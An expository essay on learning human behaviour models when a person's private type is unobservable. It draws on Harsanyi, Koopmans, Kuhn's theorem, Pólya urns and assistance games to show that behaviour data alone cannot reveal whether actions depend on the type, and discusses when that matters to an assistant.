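# Learning a model of human behaviour when the person's private type cannot be observed

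## Hidden types and human policies

A human model is a rule for predicting what a person will do. Economists build such models to forecast how shoppers will respond to a new product, and roboticists build them so that robots can work beside people without getting in the way. Developers of AI assistants need them too, because an assistant can only help with a task if it has some information about what the person is trying to do. Model builders work from observed behaviour, which often depends on something only the person knows, such as a goal, a preference or a belief. Game theorists call this private feature the person's type, written here as θ (theta).

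The learner observes a person's actions but not their type, so it may be unable to infer the type from an action, or even to tell whether the type affected the action.

A person stands in front of two shelves and wants one item. On each occasion, the item they want is on the left shelf with probability 0.6 and on the right shelf with probability 0.4. The person points at a shelf, and over many occasions they point left 60% of the time. An assistant, such as a robot arm, watches the pointing and must then fetch one item. Deciding whether the matching percentages justify concluding that the person points at what they want is harder than it looks, and requires some terminology.

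### Policies, histories and types

A human policy is a rule that gives the probability π(a | h) that a person takes action a after history h. The history is everything observable so far, including the situations that came up, the person's actions and the assistant's actions, but never the person's type. In the shelf example, it might contain the stock on each shelf, each time the person pointed and every item the assistant fetched.

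The standard way of reasoning about types goes back to the game theorist John Harsanyi's three-part article of 1967–68, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. Harsanyi (1967) wanted to analyse games whose players do not know each other's payoffs. In one of his examples, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs. A firm's best price depends on what it believes about its rival's costs, on what it thinks the rival believes about the firm's own costs, and so on without end.

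Harsanyi solved this by imagining that nature assigns every player a type by lottery before play begins. Each player sees only their own type, but all of them know the lottery's odds, which statisticians call a prior. A single probability distribution then replaces the endless chain of guesses about guesses, and each player can use it to calculate what their own type implies about the others.

A type in this sense can be a belief as well as a preference. In the example of the two firms, a firm's type covers its costs, its finances and how much it knows about its rival. Harsanyi also defined a normalized strategy, a function that specifies what a player would do for each type the player might have. A human policy that depends on the type is the same idea with probabilities added.

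The lottery is a fiction, since nobody exists without preferences and then receives some. Harsanyi offered another reading that avoids this problem, in which chance selects the players from a population of people of different types. He compared this view to that of an outside observer who knows the odds but cannot predict which individuals will be selected. An assistant is in a similar but usually worse position, because Harsanyi's observer knows the prior and the form of the payoffs, while a system that learns from data may have to estimate both.

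### Noise, situations and habits

Several other things make people's behaviour vary, and it is easy to confuse them with a type.

Some of the variation in a person's actions is noise, meaning the randomness that remains when their history and type are held fixed. Someone who wants the left item may still point right one time in twenty because their hand slips. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a common model of noise in which people choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so good actions are likely but bad ones remain possible. The difference between noise and type matters to anyone who wants to help, because a person whose hand slipped still wants the left item, and giving them the right one would not be good for them.

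Behaviour also varies with the observable situation. If the person points left only when the right shelf is empty, and the assistant's camera can see both shelves, the learner can explain the pointing from the history without a type. If no camera covers the right shelf, the person knows whether it is empty but the learner does not, and this can mislead the learner in much the same way as a type. An engineer can fix this by installing another camera, but a camera cannot record a preference.

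Habits are harder to separate out, because a habit and a lasting preference both produce long runs of the same action. A person may point left today only because they pointed left yesterday. Yesterday's action is part of the history h, so a habit makes the person's policy depend on h. If the habit is strong, the policy may not depend on their type at all.

Economists met this problem decades ago. James Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* distinguishes true state dependence, in which going through an event changes a person's later chances of going through it again, from spurious state dependence, in which people differed all along in some lasting, unmeasured way. In the classic example, people who have had one accident may be more likely to have another because the accident changed them, or because they were accident-prone from the start. According to the paper, early researchers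 tried and failed to separate these explanations by counting accidents across a population at one time. Bates and Neyman showed in 1951 that the task requires records that follow individuals over time, although even these may not always be enough.

### Types that last and types that change

A person's type can last for life or be new on each occasion. A dislike of peanuts is nearly permanent, while the wish for a particular item from a shelf may last a minute. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identifying Behavioral Types* that the types in the same model of choice can represent either different people in a population or one person's states of mind at different times.

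The choice between these readings changes what a record of behaviour looks like. Suppose, just for illustration, that everyone points at the shelf they want. If types are permanent, 60% of people always point left and 40% always point right, so the chance that a randomly chosen person points left twice in a row is 0.6. If each person's type is new every time, the chance is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. In general, given the situations that arise and the assistant's actions, the probability of a person's actions a₁ to a_T is

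- with a permanent type: Σ_θ P(θ) · π(a₁ | h₁, θ) · … · π(a_T | h_T, θ)
- with a new, independent type each time: [Σ_θ P(θ) π(a₁ | h₁, θ)] · … · [Σ_θ P(θ) π(a_T | h_T, θ)]

Here P(θ) is the prior and Σ_θ sums over all possible types. If the type is permanent, the learner averages over types once for the whole record, so yesterday's actions can carry information about what the person wants today. If the type is redrawn independently on each occasion, as in the shelf example, the learner averages separately for each occasion, and yesterday's wishes give no information about today's.

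### Two hypotheses about a person

The question of whether someone acts on their type can now take a precise form. There are two hypotheses:

- **Type-independent policy:** the person's action probabilities are π(a | h). Once the history is fixed, they are the same whatever the type.
- **Type-conditioned policy:** the action probabilities are π(a | h, θ), and for at least one history they differ between at least two types.

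A person whose policy is independent of their type can still have preferences. They may badly want the item on the right yet point left six times in ten, perhaps because pointing is a workplace ritual unrelated to the order. Their type matters to how well the assistant serves them, but it doesn't influence where they point.

In the shelf example, a type-independent person points left with probability 0.6 whichever item they want. One kind of type-conditioned person always points at the shelf holding the item they want. Both point left 60% of the time, so how often they point left can't distinguish them. The next section contains a proof that this problem is general.

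### What unlimited data could settle

A natural response is to collect more data. Whether that helps depends on which of two problems the learner has.

With a small sample, the learner's estimates are imprecise. After 100 independent occasions, the observed share of left-pointing will typically miss the true 60% by about 5 percentage points, and after 10,000 occasions by about half a point. More observations reduce this error, but the other problem would remain even if the learner knew the 60% exactly, because several explanations may fit that figure.

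The economist Tjalling Koopmans named the second problem. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), he called a quantity identifiable if exact knowledge of the probability distribution of the observations would determine it. No finite sample provides such knowledge, but assuming it removes sampling error and leaves what he described as "the limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is subject". *A general theory of identification* (2020) distinguishes identification, which concerns what can be learned from data, from statistical inference, which concerns how to learn it.

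Koopmans's example shows how a parameter can fail to be identifiable. An economist records the price p and quantity q of a good in each period. Each pair is the point where a demand line, q + αp + ε = u, crosses a supply line, q + γp + η = v, where u and v are random shifts that the economist cannot observe. Suppose someone adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the result as the demand equation. Its price coefficient is (2α + γ)/3 instead of α, but every price and quantity that satisfies the two true equations also satisfies this false one. If the false line slopes in the direction that economic theory requires, and the economist assumes nothing further about the random shifts, no number of observations will show that it is wrong.

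Recording rainfall can let the economist identify the demand line. Suppose the good is a crop, and rainfall affects its supply but has no direct effect on demand and no connection with the random shifts in either. Mixing any of the supply equation into the demand equation then adds a rainfall term, which doesn't belong in a demand equation, so the economist can detect the mixture. The supply line still can't be identified, because mixing some of the demand equation into the supply equation produces no such term. If rainfall turns out not to affect supply, the economist can't identify either line.

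Identifiability therefore depends on what the learner assumes and what kind of data it has. Manski (2022) argues in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that more data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem, and that only stronger assumptions or different kinds of data can reduce it. How the learner gathers data also matters. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) treats two models as observationally equivalent under a given way of acting if they assign the same likelihood to every history it can produce. A learner that has settled on a wrong model equivalent to the truth in this sense will never correct it by gathering more data in the same way. Acting differently might correct it, because the two models can assign different likelihoods to histories that the original way of acting could not produce.

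### The assistance game

An assistant acts as well as watches, and its actions have consequences for the person. The assistance game is a model of this situation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In its simplest form it runs as follows:

1. Nature draws a type θ, and only the person sees it.
2. The person takes an action a.
3. The assistant sees a, but not θ, and responds with an action b.
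4. Both receive the same reward, r(a, b; θ).

In the shelf example, θ is the shelf with the item that the person wants, a is the pointing and b is the fetching.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this simple version over many rounds and allows θ to change in each round. In the original definition, the person and robot act repeatedly in a world whose state changes, and both observe that state and each other's actions, but θ is drawn once and stays fixed. Both policies may depend on the whole history, but only the person's may also depend on θ. The person may also use a policy that does not depend on θ, though this is usually unwise.

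This game differs from Harsanyi's game between competing firms because the players share a reward. A firm may prefer to hide its costs, but the person here gains nothing by hiding their type and often gains by revealing it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an office that needs paperclips and staples. The person can make two items in total, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The type θ is a number between 0 and 1. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, so 50 of each is always worth 50. Since 90 paperclips are worth 90θ, the robot should make only paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9. The person's two items are worth at most 2. They matter mainly because the robot can learn about θ from them, and how much it learns depends on the human policy it assumes.

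### Learning from records and learning from rewards

A system can learn in such a setting in two broad ways, which differ in what it observes.

In imitation learning, the learner has records of someone else's actions and receives no reward signal. The simplest version is behaviour cloning, in which the learner is trained to predict the person's action from the recorded history. In the shelf example, the records would show where the person pointed on many occasions, and a well-trained model would predict "left" with probability 0.6. A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, uses the same kind of records to infer the reward that the person was pursuing. It has to assume that the person acts optimally or nearly so, and even then, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, many different rewards will generally fit the same behaviour.

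In reinforcement learning, the learner acts and receives rewards but still does not see the type. In the model of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the assistant observes the person's action, its own action and the resulting reward, but it cannot calculate what reward a different action would have produced. The observed reward, r(a, b; θ), depends on the type, so it can provide information that is missing from a file that records only pointing.

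*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) formalises this contrast by proving that records of histories, actions and outcomes do not, in general, determine what would happen if the learner chose the action itself. One of the two constructions in the proof relies on a variable that the demonstrator could see but the records left out. In the family of environments that the theorem covers, the learner can resolve the ambiguity with a single well-chosen action.

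## Why behaviour alone cannot show that a person acts on a hidden type

A person who points left 60% of the time may be pointing at what they want, or their pointing may have nothing to do with what they want. Behaviour data can't settle the matter. The argument for this rests on four premises:

1. The learner sees histories and actions, but no types and no outcome that depends on the type.
2. The type affects the record only through the person's actions. The assistant's actions and the situations that arise depend on the history alone.
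3. The learner has not ruled out any policy in advance, so the person's actions may depend on the history, the type or both in any way at all.
4. The person remembers what they have seen and done.

Given these premises, every type-conditioned policy has an observationally equivalent type-independent policy, which gives each possible record the same probability as the original policy does. Every type-independent policy that is at least partly random also has an observationally equivalent type-conditioned policy. The randomness is needed because if the history always determined a person's action, all types would act alike and the type could not matter. Behaviour data therefore cannot show whether people act on their type.

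### One choice per person

Suppose the learner sees one choice from each of a very large number of people, all in the same situation. All it can learn is how often people take each action, which is the average over types

Σ_θ P(θ) π(a | θ).

Many combinations of prior and policy give the same average. Suppose 60% of people point left and the learner somehow knows that exactly 60% want the left item. It still can't tell how pointing relates to wanting, because each row of this table fits the data:

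| Chance of pointing left for people who want the left item | Chance of pointing left for people who want the right item | Overall share pointing left |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 90% | 15% | 60% |
| 33⅓% | 100% | 60% |

In the second row, everyone who points left wants the left item, but in the last row, two thirds of those who point left want the right one.

Game theorists also have reason to doubt that random-looking behaviour is really random. Some games have equilibria in which the players must randomise with exact odds, although each player is indifferent between the actions and so has no reason to keep to those odds. In 1973 Harsanyi showed that such behaviour can arise among players who never randomise, if each has a small stake in the outcome that the others can't see. This result is now known as the purification theorem.

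In a two-player game, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 2. In one equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability 2/3. In a second version of the game, each player also has a private penalty for cooperating, equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, where a negative penalty is a bonus. In the new equilibrium, a player cooperates whenever their penalty is below 0.2, which happens 60% of the time. (If the other player cooperates 60% of the time, cooperating is worth 2.6 minus the penalty and defecting is worth 2.4.) Each player's penalty determines their choice, but to an observer who can't see the penalties, the players look like they are choosing at random, with a 60% chance of cooperating. As the range of possible penalties shrinks towards zero, the share of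 cooperation approaches 2/3.

Harsanyi's proof assumes that the private part of each player's payoff is independent of the other players', and the result fails in some unusual games. Where the result applies, choosing at random and acting on a hidden type produce nearly the same behaviour, and theory gives no reason to assume by default that people choose at random.

### Following people over time

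Records of several choices by each person contain more information than records of one. With enough of them, a learner can easily tell people who toss a 60/40 coin each time from a population in which 60% always point left, because people who toss the coin less often point the same way every time.

However, the coin is only one policy that ignores the type. Another, which depends on the history, is to point left with probability 0.6 on the first occasion and then repeat that choice forever. This policy produces only lefts 60% of the time and only rights 40% of the time, exactly as the permanent types do.

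The same trick works for any type-conditioned policy. Let b₁ to b_T be the assistant's actions and let σ(b | h, a) be the probability that it takes action b after history h and the person's action a. If the person's type is permanent, the probability of a whole record is

[σ(b₁ | h₁, a₁) · … · σ(b_T | h_T, a_T)] × Σ_θ P(θ) π(a₁ | h₁, θ) · … · π(a_T | h_T, θ).

New situations may also arise by chance. Their probabilities don't depend on the type either, so they belong in the first bracket.

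Call the sum on the right W_T. Let W_t be the same sum with only the first t choices included, and let W₀ = 1. The proof then takes three steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person has type θ, given the history before choice t, is P(θ | h_t) = P(θ) π(a₁ | h₁, θ) · … · π(a_{t−1} | h_{t−1}, θ) / W_{t−1}.
2. Define the marginal policy as m(a | h_t) = Σ_θ P(θ | h_t) π(a | h_t, θ). Substituting the first formula into this one gives m(a_t | h_t) = W_t / W_{t−1}.
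3. Multiply these ratios together for a whole record. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so the product is W_T / W₀ = W_T, which is what the type-conditioned policy gave.

If W_{t−1} is zero, the history never occurs and m can take any value there.

The formula for m sums over all types, so its value depends only on the action and the history. A person could therefore follow m without knowing their own type, or without having one.

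In the third row of the table, people who want the left item point left 90% of the time, and people who want the right item do so 15% of the time. If types are permanent, someone who points left the first time is 90% likely to want the left item, so the chance that they point left again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 82.5%. If they point right the first time, the chance that they point left next is about 26%. The learner cannot distinguish these preferences from a habit, because a person with no relevant preferences could produce the same records. That person would point left 60% of the time at first, then 82.5% of the time after a left and about 26% of the time after a right, with suitable probabilities after longer histories.

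### Turning chance into types

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose people act at random, following a policy π(a | h) that does not depend on type. If types can change between occasions, we can redescribe each random choice as the person acting on a temporary wish. Permanent types require a slightly longer argument.

Imagine that, before the first occasion, the person goes through every possible history and draws an action for each, using the probabilities in π. Let the resulting plan be their type. From then on they follow the plan, and nothing they do is random. The probability that a person's plan contains the actions in a given record is π(a₁ | h₁) · … · π(a_T | h_T), because the plan used a separate draw for each history and no history occurs twice in a record. The random policy gives the same probability.

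With two occasions and a coin that gives left 60% of the time and right 40%, a plan has to cover three cases: the first choice, the choice after a left and the choice after a right. That makes eight possible plans. The plan "left first, left after a left, right after a right" has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.144. The plan that differs only in choosing left after a right has probability 0.216. These are the only two plans that produce two lefts in a row, so the probability of two lefts is 0.36, the same as from flipping the coin twice.

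A type only has to be something that the person knows and the learner doesn't, so a list of coin tosses qualifies even if it hardly seems like a preference. It is also easy to invent preferences to match any plan, such as a desire to do exactly what the plan specifies. Ruling out such strange preferences may well be sensible, but then the learner is relying on an assumption about people that it did not get from their behaviour.

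### Kuhn's theorem

Game theorists know this equivalence from Harold Kuhn's 1953 comparison of two ways for a player to randomise. A player using a mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before the game, while a player using a behaviour strategy randomises afresh at each decision. A population of permanent, deterministic types corresponds to a mixed strategy, and a type-independent policy to a behaviour strategy. Types that act with some noise also correspond to a mixed strategy, since the noise can become part of the plan.

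Kuhn's theorem concerns the harder direction, from mixed strategies to behaviour strategies, and requires perfect recall. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, quote Kuhn's explanation that the rules must allow each player "to remember everything she knew at previous moves and all of her choices". They point out that most textbooks prove only that perfect recall guarantees an equivalent behaviour strategy for every mixed one. Kuhn also proved the converse, that a game must have perfect recall if every mixed strategy has such an equivalent. The argument about hidden types therefore needs the assumption of perfect recall.

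Going from behaviour strategies to mixed ones requires less. The player only has to distinguish each decision in a play of the game from the others, which a person who remembers the history can always do. In *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form*, Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2020) call a plan whose parts are drawn independently, like the plans above, a product-mixed strategy. They prove that under perfect recall every mixed strategy is equivalent to a product-mixed strategy.

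The equivalence also holds with more than two shelves. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2022), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, prove it for players who choose from a continuous range of actions, as when a person can point in any direction. Their version requires the player to make a finite number of decisions, but the order need not be fixed in advance.

### The assistant's own moves

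An assistant can do more than observe. It could fetch the wrong item on purpose and see how the person reacts, or ask them what they want. Acting differently can sometimes separate models that agree under one way of acting, so one might hope that a clever enough assistant could break this tie.

The assistant cannot reveal whether the person acts on a hidden type by choosing its actions differently, because its policy drops out of the proof. The policy's factors σ(b | h, a) don't depend on the person's type, so they come outside the sum over types and cancel from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule. The assistant's actions can still affect the learner's beliefs about the type, because they change which situations the person faces and therefore what the person does. But the marginal policy already gives the right probabilities for the person's actions in all of those situations, whether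 the assistant fetches helpfully, fetches at random or runs an elaborate series of tests.

Because σ cancels out of the formula for m, a single type-independent policy works against every assistant. This is stronger than the theorem as Heymann and colleagues state it, which guarantees an equivalent behaviour strategy once the other players' strategies are fixed. Read literally, their theorem would allow each assistant to require a different type-independent policy, and an assistant that switched policies might then detect the difference.

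Asking the person questions doesn't help either, because an answer is one more action, and its probability may depend on the type or only on the history. A person who says "the left one" may be reporting a wish or following a script. Most people would assume it's a wish, usually correctly, but they would be relying on what they already know about how people answer questions. Reward feedback is different, because the reward r(a, b; θ) depends directly on the type and its probability stays inside the sum.

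### A habit and a type that agree on every sequence

The type-independent policies so far may look contrived, since few people go through life repeating their first choice forever. A more natural example comes from a model named after the mathematician George Pólya. An urn contains three balls marked "left" and two marked "right". On each occasion the person draws a ball, points accordingly, and puts the ball back along with another of the same kind. Every choice makes the same choice more likely in future. After n choices, of which ℓ were left, the chance of pointing left is

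(3 + ℓ) / (5 + n).

This is a simple model of habit formation, and the person's type plays no part in it.

In a second population, nobody forms habits. Each person points left with a fixed probability q that only they know. Across the population, q follows the Beta(3, 2) distribution, whose density is 12q²(1 − q). The average of q is 0.6, but some people nearly always point left and others rarely do.

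The habit-former points left twice with probability 3/5 × 4/6 = 0.4. In the second population, the probability is the average of q², which is also 0.4. The two models agree on the other sequences of two choices as well, while two of the earlier models do not:

| Model | Left, left | Left, right | Right, left | Right, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tosses a 60/40 coin | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
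| 60% always point left, 40% always right | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Habit-former with the urn | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fixed personal probability from Beta(3, 2) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The agreement extends to sequences of any length. For a record with ℓ lefts and r rights, in any order, both models give the probability

12 · (ℓ + 2)! · (r + 1)! / (ℓ + r + 4)!

Multiplying the successive fractions gives this for the urn, and averaging q^ℓ(1 − q)^r over the population gives it for the fixed types.

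The two populations look alike even in the long run. Each new ball matters less as the urn fills up, so every habit-former's share of lefts eventually settles, and across many habit-formers the settled shares follow the same Beta(3, 2) distribution. Habit-formers all start out the same, and the luck of their early draws decides where they end up, yet one who points left 85% of the time after 10,000 choices seems to have a firm and lasting preference.

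A theorem by Bruno de Finetti explains why the match is exact. In the urn model, the probability of a sequence depends only on how many lefts and rights it contains, not on their order. Statisticians call such sequences exchangeable. De Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of two-way choices has the same probabilities as a population of people with fixed personal probabilities, and that only one distribution of those personal probabilities produces the match. Every habit of this kind therefore matches exactly one model with fixed personal probabilities.

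Order does matter for other habits. Suppose a person starts with a 60% chance of pointing left and then repeats their latest choice 90% of the time. The sequence left, left, right has probability 0.054, while left, right, left has probability 0.006. No population in which each person has a fixed probability of pointing left could produce this difference. Finding it in the data would rule out that simplest kind of type, but the complete plans described earlier would still fit.

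### Heterogeneity and state dependence

In the language of *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, the urn is a case of true state dependence and the fixed probabilities are a case of heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between people. Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021), in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, put both explanations into one equation. In their example, a firm operates in a market during a given period if

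α + βy + ε ≥ 0.

Here α is a lasting feature of the firm that the economist can't observe, y is 1 if the firm operated in the previous period and 0 if it didn't, and ε is a passing shock. Differences in α between firms are heterogeneity, and β measures state dependence. With a short record, the economist can't recover the distribution of α, because it could have any shape and the data give only a finite list of probabilities, one for each possible history of operating or not. But the economist can measure the average effect of the past on the present from as few as four periods by assuming a particular distribution for the shocks.

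The distinction between the two explanations also depends on when the record begins. *Individual Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Nerlove, 2014) traces the history of this distinction and remarks that differences between individuals may come partly from their past paths. Someone who joins the study with a strong leaning towards the left shelf may have acquired it by pointing left for years before anyone was watching. The learner cannot observe that earlier past, just as it cannot observe a preference, so the past can take the place of a type in every formula above. To separate habits from types, the learner therefore needs some assumption about what happened before its records begin.

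### Should the simpler model win?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists commonly prefer the simplest. A learner could do the same here, but it would have to treat its conclusion as a result of that preference rather than of the data. Two observationally equivalent models give every record the same probability, so by Bayes' rule their relative odds never change. If the learner initially assigns one model three times the probability of the other because it is simpler, that ratio will be the same after a million observations.

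Simplicity does not consistently favour one side either. In the original shelf example, a learner needs one number to describe either a coin that comes up left 60% of the time or a person who wants the left item 60% of the time and points at what they want. The urn and the Beta distribution each need the same two numbers, 3 and 2. With noisy permanent types, the type-conditioned model is much simpler. It needs three numbers, while the equivalent type-independent policy has different odds for many histories, and the easiest way to write these down is to describe the types and apply Bayes' rule. A plain coin, however, is simpler than permanent deterministic types, because it still needs only one number, while there are more than two billion possible plans over five occasions.

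Observationally equivalent models make identical predictions about behaviour, so choosing the simpler one cannot improve those predictions. When models' predictions differ, preferring simple ones often improves prediction because complicated models fit accidents in the data and then predict badly.

### People forget

The equivalence assumes that people remember their whole history, but nobody does. A permanent type carries information from one occasion to the next without any effort by the person. Without a type, the person has to remember that information, so someone who forgets can't follow every marginal policy.

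In the extreme case where a person can't remember earlier choices or see any trace of them, their choices must be independent given the situation. If 60% of people point left every time and the rest point right every time, memoryless coin-tossing can't explain it. Heymann and colleagues describe a single player who acts through two agents, Alice and Bob, who move simultaneously without seeing each other's choices, so perfect recall fails. A plan chosen in advance can make the two always match, but if each tosses a fair coin separately, they match only half the time. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* (1994) describes two kinds of extra information that strategies can contain when recall is imperfect, one of which occurs only in mixed strategies.

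Partial forgetting can also help distinguish the two explanations. In the earlier example, the noisy types point left 90% or 15% of the time. After two lefts, the chance of a third is about 89%. After a right and then a left, the chance of another left is only about 54%. The latest choice is left in both cases, so a person acting only on their memory of that choice would have to act the same way in both. A learner who knew that people remember only their latest choice could therefore conclude that something other than memory influenced their behaviour.

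It is hard to know what people remember. If choices from two occasions ago help predict the current one, the cause could be a hidden type or a longer memory. That memory could be an unconscious physical habit, or even a worn patch on the floor by the left shelf. Memory can also be faulty. Foo and Schipper study games in which players are unaware of some features and may invent past events to explain how they got where they are. They show that perfect recall is not enough for Kuhn's theorem to hold in such games. The theorem also needs a condition that rules out false beliefs about past actions.

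Forgetting can also be evidence against types. A person who acts on a permanent type without noise, and can't tell today's occasion from yesterday's, must do the same thing on both days. Choosing left yesterday and right today would refute that account. The learner's conclusions from forgetting therefore depend on a detailed theory of human memory, which must come from a source other than the behaviour data.

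### Forcing a choice

The most promising objection is that an experiment could tell the two models apart, since experiments are supposed to distinguish causes from mere signs. In the urn model, pointing left makes a person more likely to point left again. If each person instead has a fixed probability of pointing left, doing so is only evidence of what that probability already was.

Aguirregabiria and Carro describe such an experiment with their firms. An economist would assign firms at random to two groups, making one group operate in the market and keeping the other out. One period later, the firms would choose for themselves, and the economist would compare the share operating in each group. The difference would be the average effect of having operated before. Because the assignment is random, lasting differences between firms couldn't explain it. Aguirregabiria and Carro also discuss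 a gentler version, in which some firms receive a large temporary subsidy to operate.

The same experiment is possible with the shelves. On the first occasion, the assistant makes a random half of the people point left and the rest point right. On the second, everyone chooses freely. If a forced choice adds a ball to the urn just as a free one does, habit-formers will point left with probability 4/6 after a forced left and 3/6 after a forced right. People with fixed personal probabilities will point left 60% of the time in both groups. The experiment can therefore distinguish the two models, even though they give the same probability to every sequence of free choices.

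That is consistent with Kuhn's theorem. The person knows they were made to point left, so the forced choice is part of the history, and a policy may depend on it. The proof therefore still holds. Every type takes the only available action with probability 1, so a forced choice is no evidence about the type and leaves P(θ | h) unchanged. The marginal policy for the fixed personal probabilities therefore ignores forced choices. It is an urn to which the person adds a ball only after choosing freely. Someone whose habits form from their free choices but not from forced ones would behave the same way, and the experiment would show no difference between the groups.

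A difference of one sixth wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose people have fixed personal probabilities, but on the next choice after a forced one, they repeat the forced choice one time in six and otherwise choose as usual. They will point left two thirds of the time after a forced left and half the time after a forced right, just like the habit-formers. Later choices might distinguish these people from the habit-formers, but by the plan construction, some other population of types would match the habit-formers on those choices too.

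The experiment is still worth running, because a difference between the groups shows that forcing a choice changes what people do next, which rules out choice probabilities that never change. But it measures the effect of a forced choice, which may differ from the effect of a free one, so a learner must assume the two effects are the same to draw conclusions about ordinary habits. Aguirregabiria and Carro's equation builds in this assumption, because y is 1 for any firm that operated in the previous period, whether or not it chose to.

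## When an assistant needs to know

Whether people act on a hidden type can matter a great deal to an assistant or not at all, depending mostly on what the assistant is rewarded for.

### When the question is idle

Suppose a robot shares a workspace with the person from the shelf example and has to keep its arm out of their way. Its reward depends on where the person reaches, not on what they want. For any assistant whose reward R depends only on the observable record, the average reward from following a policy σ is

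Σ P_σ(record) · R(record),

where the sum covers every possible record and P_σ(record) is the probability of that record when the assistant follows σ. By the proof in the previous section, replacing a type-conditioned policy with its marginal policy changes none of these probabilities. It therefore changes none of the averages, and the best σ under one model is also the best under the other. Planning with the marginal policy loses nothing.

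The robot needs the whole marginal policy, including how it depends on the past. For example, the permanent types point left either 90% or 15% of the time. A robot that knows only the overall figure of 60% will expect left every time, so its second prediction will be correct 60% of the time. A robot that uses the marginal policy will expect the person to repeat their first choice, so its second prediction will be correct 79% of the time. It needs no information about what the person wants.

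Game theorists have a similar result. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) studies players who neglect the link between other people's actions and their types. It proves that this neglect leaves the equilibria of a game unchanged if no player could learn anything about her own expected payoff by learning another player's type. In an auction where each bidder knows what the object is worth to her, she needs to know how high her rivals tend to bid but not why. In an auction for an oil field of unknown size, her rivals' private surveys don't change how much oil there is, but they are evidence about it. So a type can matter even when it doesn't appear in the reward, if it carries information about something that does.

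### Fetching the wrong item

In the shelf example, the assistant's reward depends on the person's type. The assistant earns 1 for fetching the item the person wants and 0 for fetching the other one. Suppose it knows that the person wants the left item 60% of the time. It could fetch whatever the person points at, or ignore the pointing and always fetch the left item.

| Assistant's rule | Average reward if pointing follows the type | Average reward if pointing is independent of the type |
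|---|---|---|
| Copy the pointing | 1 | 0.52 |
| Always fetch left | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The 0.52 is the chance that the pointing and the wanted item agree by coincidence (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Both columns have the same behaviour data, but the best rule is different.

An assistant that copies meaningless pointing loses 0.08 per occasion compared with the best rule, while one that ignores meaningful pointing loses 0.4. If p is the probability that pointing follows the type, copying is better when 0.4p > 0.08(1 − p), or p > 1/6. An assistant can therefore seriously doubt that the pointing means anything and still do better by copying it.

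Different stakes can reverse this advice. Suppose the right shelf holds a medicine that harms anyone who didn't want it, so that fetching it wrongly carries a penalty of 5. The average payoff from copying meaningless pointing is then −0.68, and the assistant should copy only if p is above 76%. Behaviour data can't change p, so the assistant has to get it from another source.

An assistant that can't determine p might ask the person which item they want. This example assumes that the answer is truthful, which behaviour data can't establish either, and that p is one half. After the person points left, they want the left item with probability 0.8, so a truthful answer raises the expected payoff by up to 0.2. After they point right, they want the right item with probability 0.7, so an answer raises it by up to 0.3. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.25, the assistant should ask only when the person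 points right. Its average payoff is then 0.78, compared with 0.76 for never asking and 0.75 for always asking.

The assistant could also ask whether the person points at what they want. When p is one half, a truthful answer is worth only 0.04 on a single occasion. But unlike an answer about today's item, which doesn't help with tomorrow's, it stays useful as long as the person's policy stays the same, so over 100 occasions it is worth 4.

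An assistant's questions can realistically be a heavy burden on the person it helps. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) describe a household robot that checks with its owner before it picks up each mug or rinses each plate. The robot would probably do nothing unwanted, but it would need so much of its owner's attention that it would be practically useless.

Some designers already separate the two predictions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant to help a simulated person build a structure without being told the design, which is θ here. One part of its neural network predicts the person's next action and another predicts θ, and the assistant plans with both. The developers could train the second part because they simulated the person and so knew the true θ, which records of real people don't include.

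### New populations, incentives and information

Even the robot that only has to stay out of the way may need to know about types if conditions change. A marginal policy is an average of what each type does, weighted by that type's share of the population. If the shares change, the robot can't update the average without knowing how each type behaves.

Suppose the robot moves to a workplace where only 30% of people want the left item. The previous section listed four policies that all produce 60% left-pointing in the original workplace. If pointing doesn't depend on type, 60% of people in the new workplace will still point left. If everyone points at what they want, 30% will. If people who want the left item point left 90% of the time and the others do so 15% of the time, the figure will be 37.5%. If people who want the right item always point left, as in the fourth policy, it will be 80%.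 Imitation learners have the same difficulty when the population differs from the one in their records.

Incentives can change too. The records may come from a time when nobody acted on the pointing, so the person had no reason to point at what they wanted. Once an assistant starts fetching whatever they point at, they have a reason to. Parekh and Losey, who study robots that learn alongside changing humans, warn that what a robot learned with the original human may fail after that human adapts to the robot.

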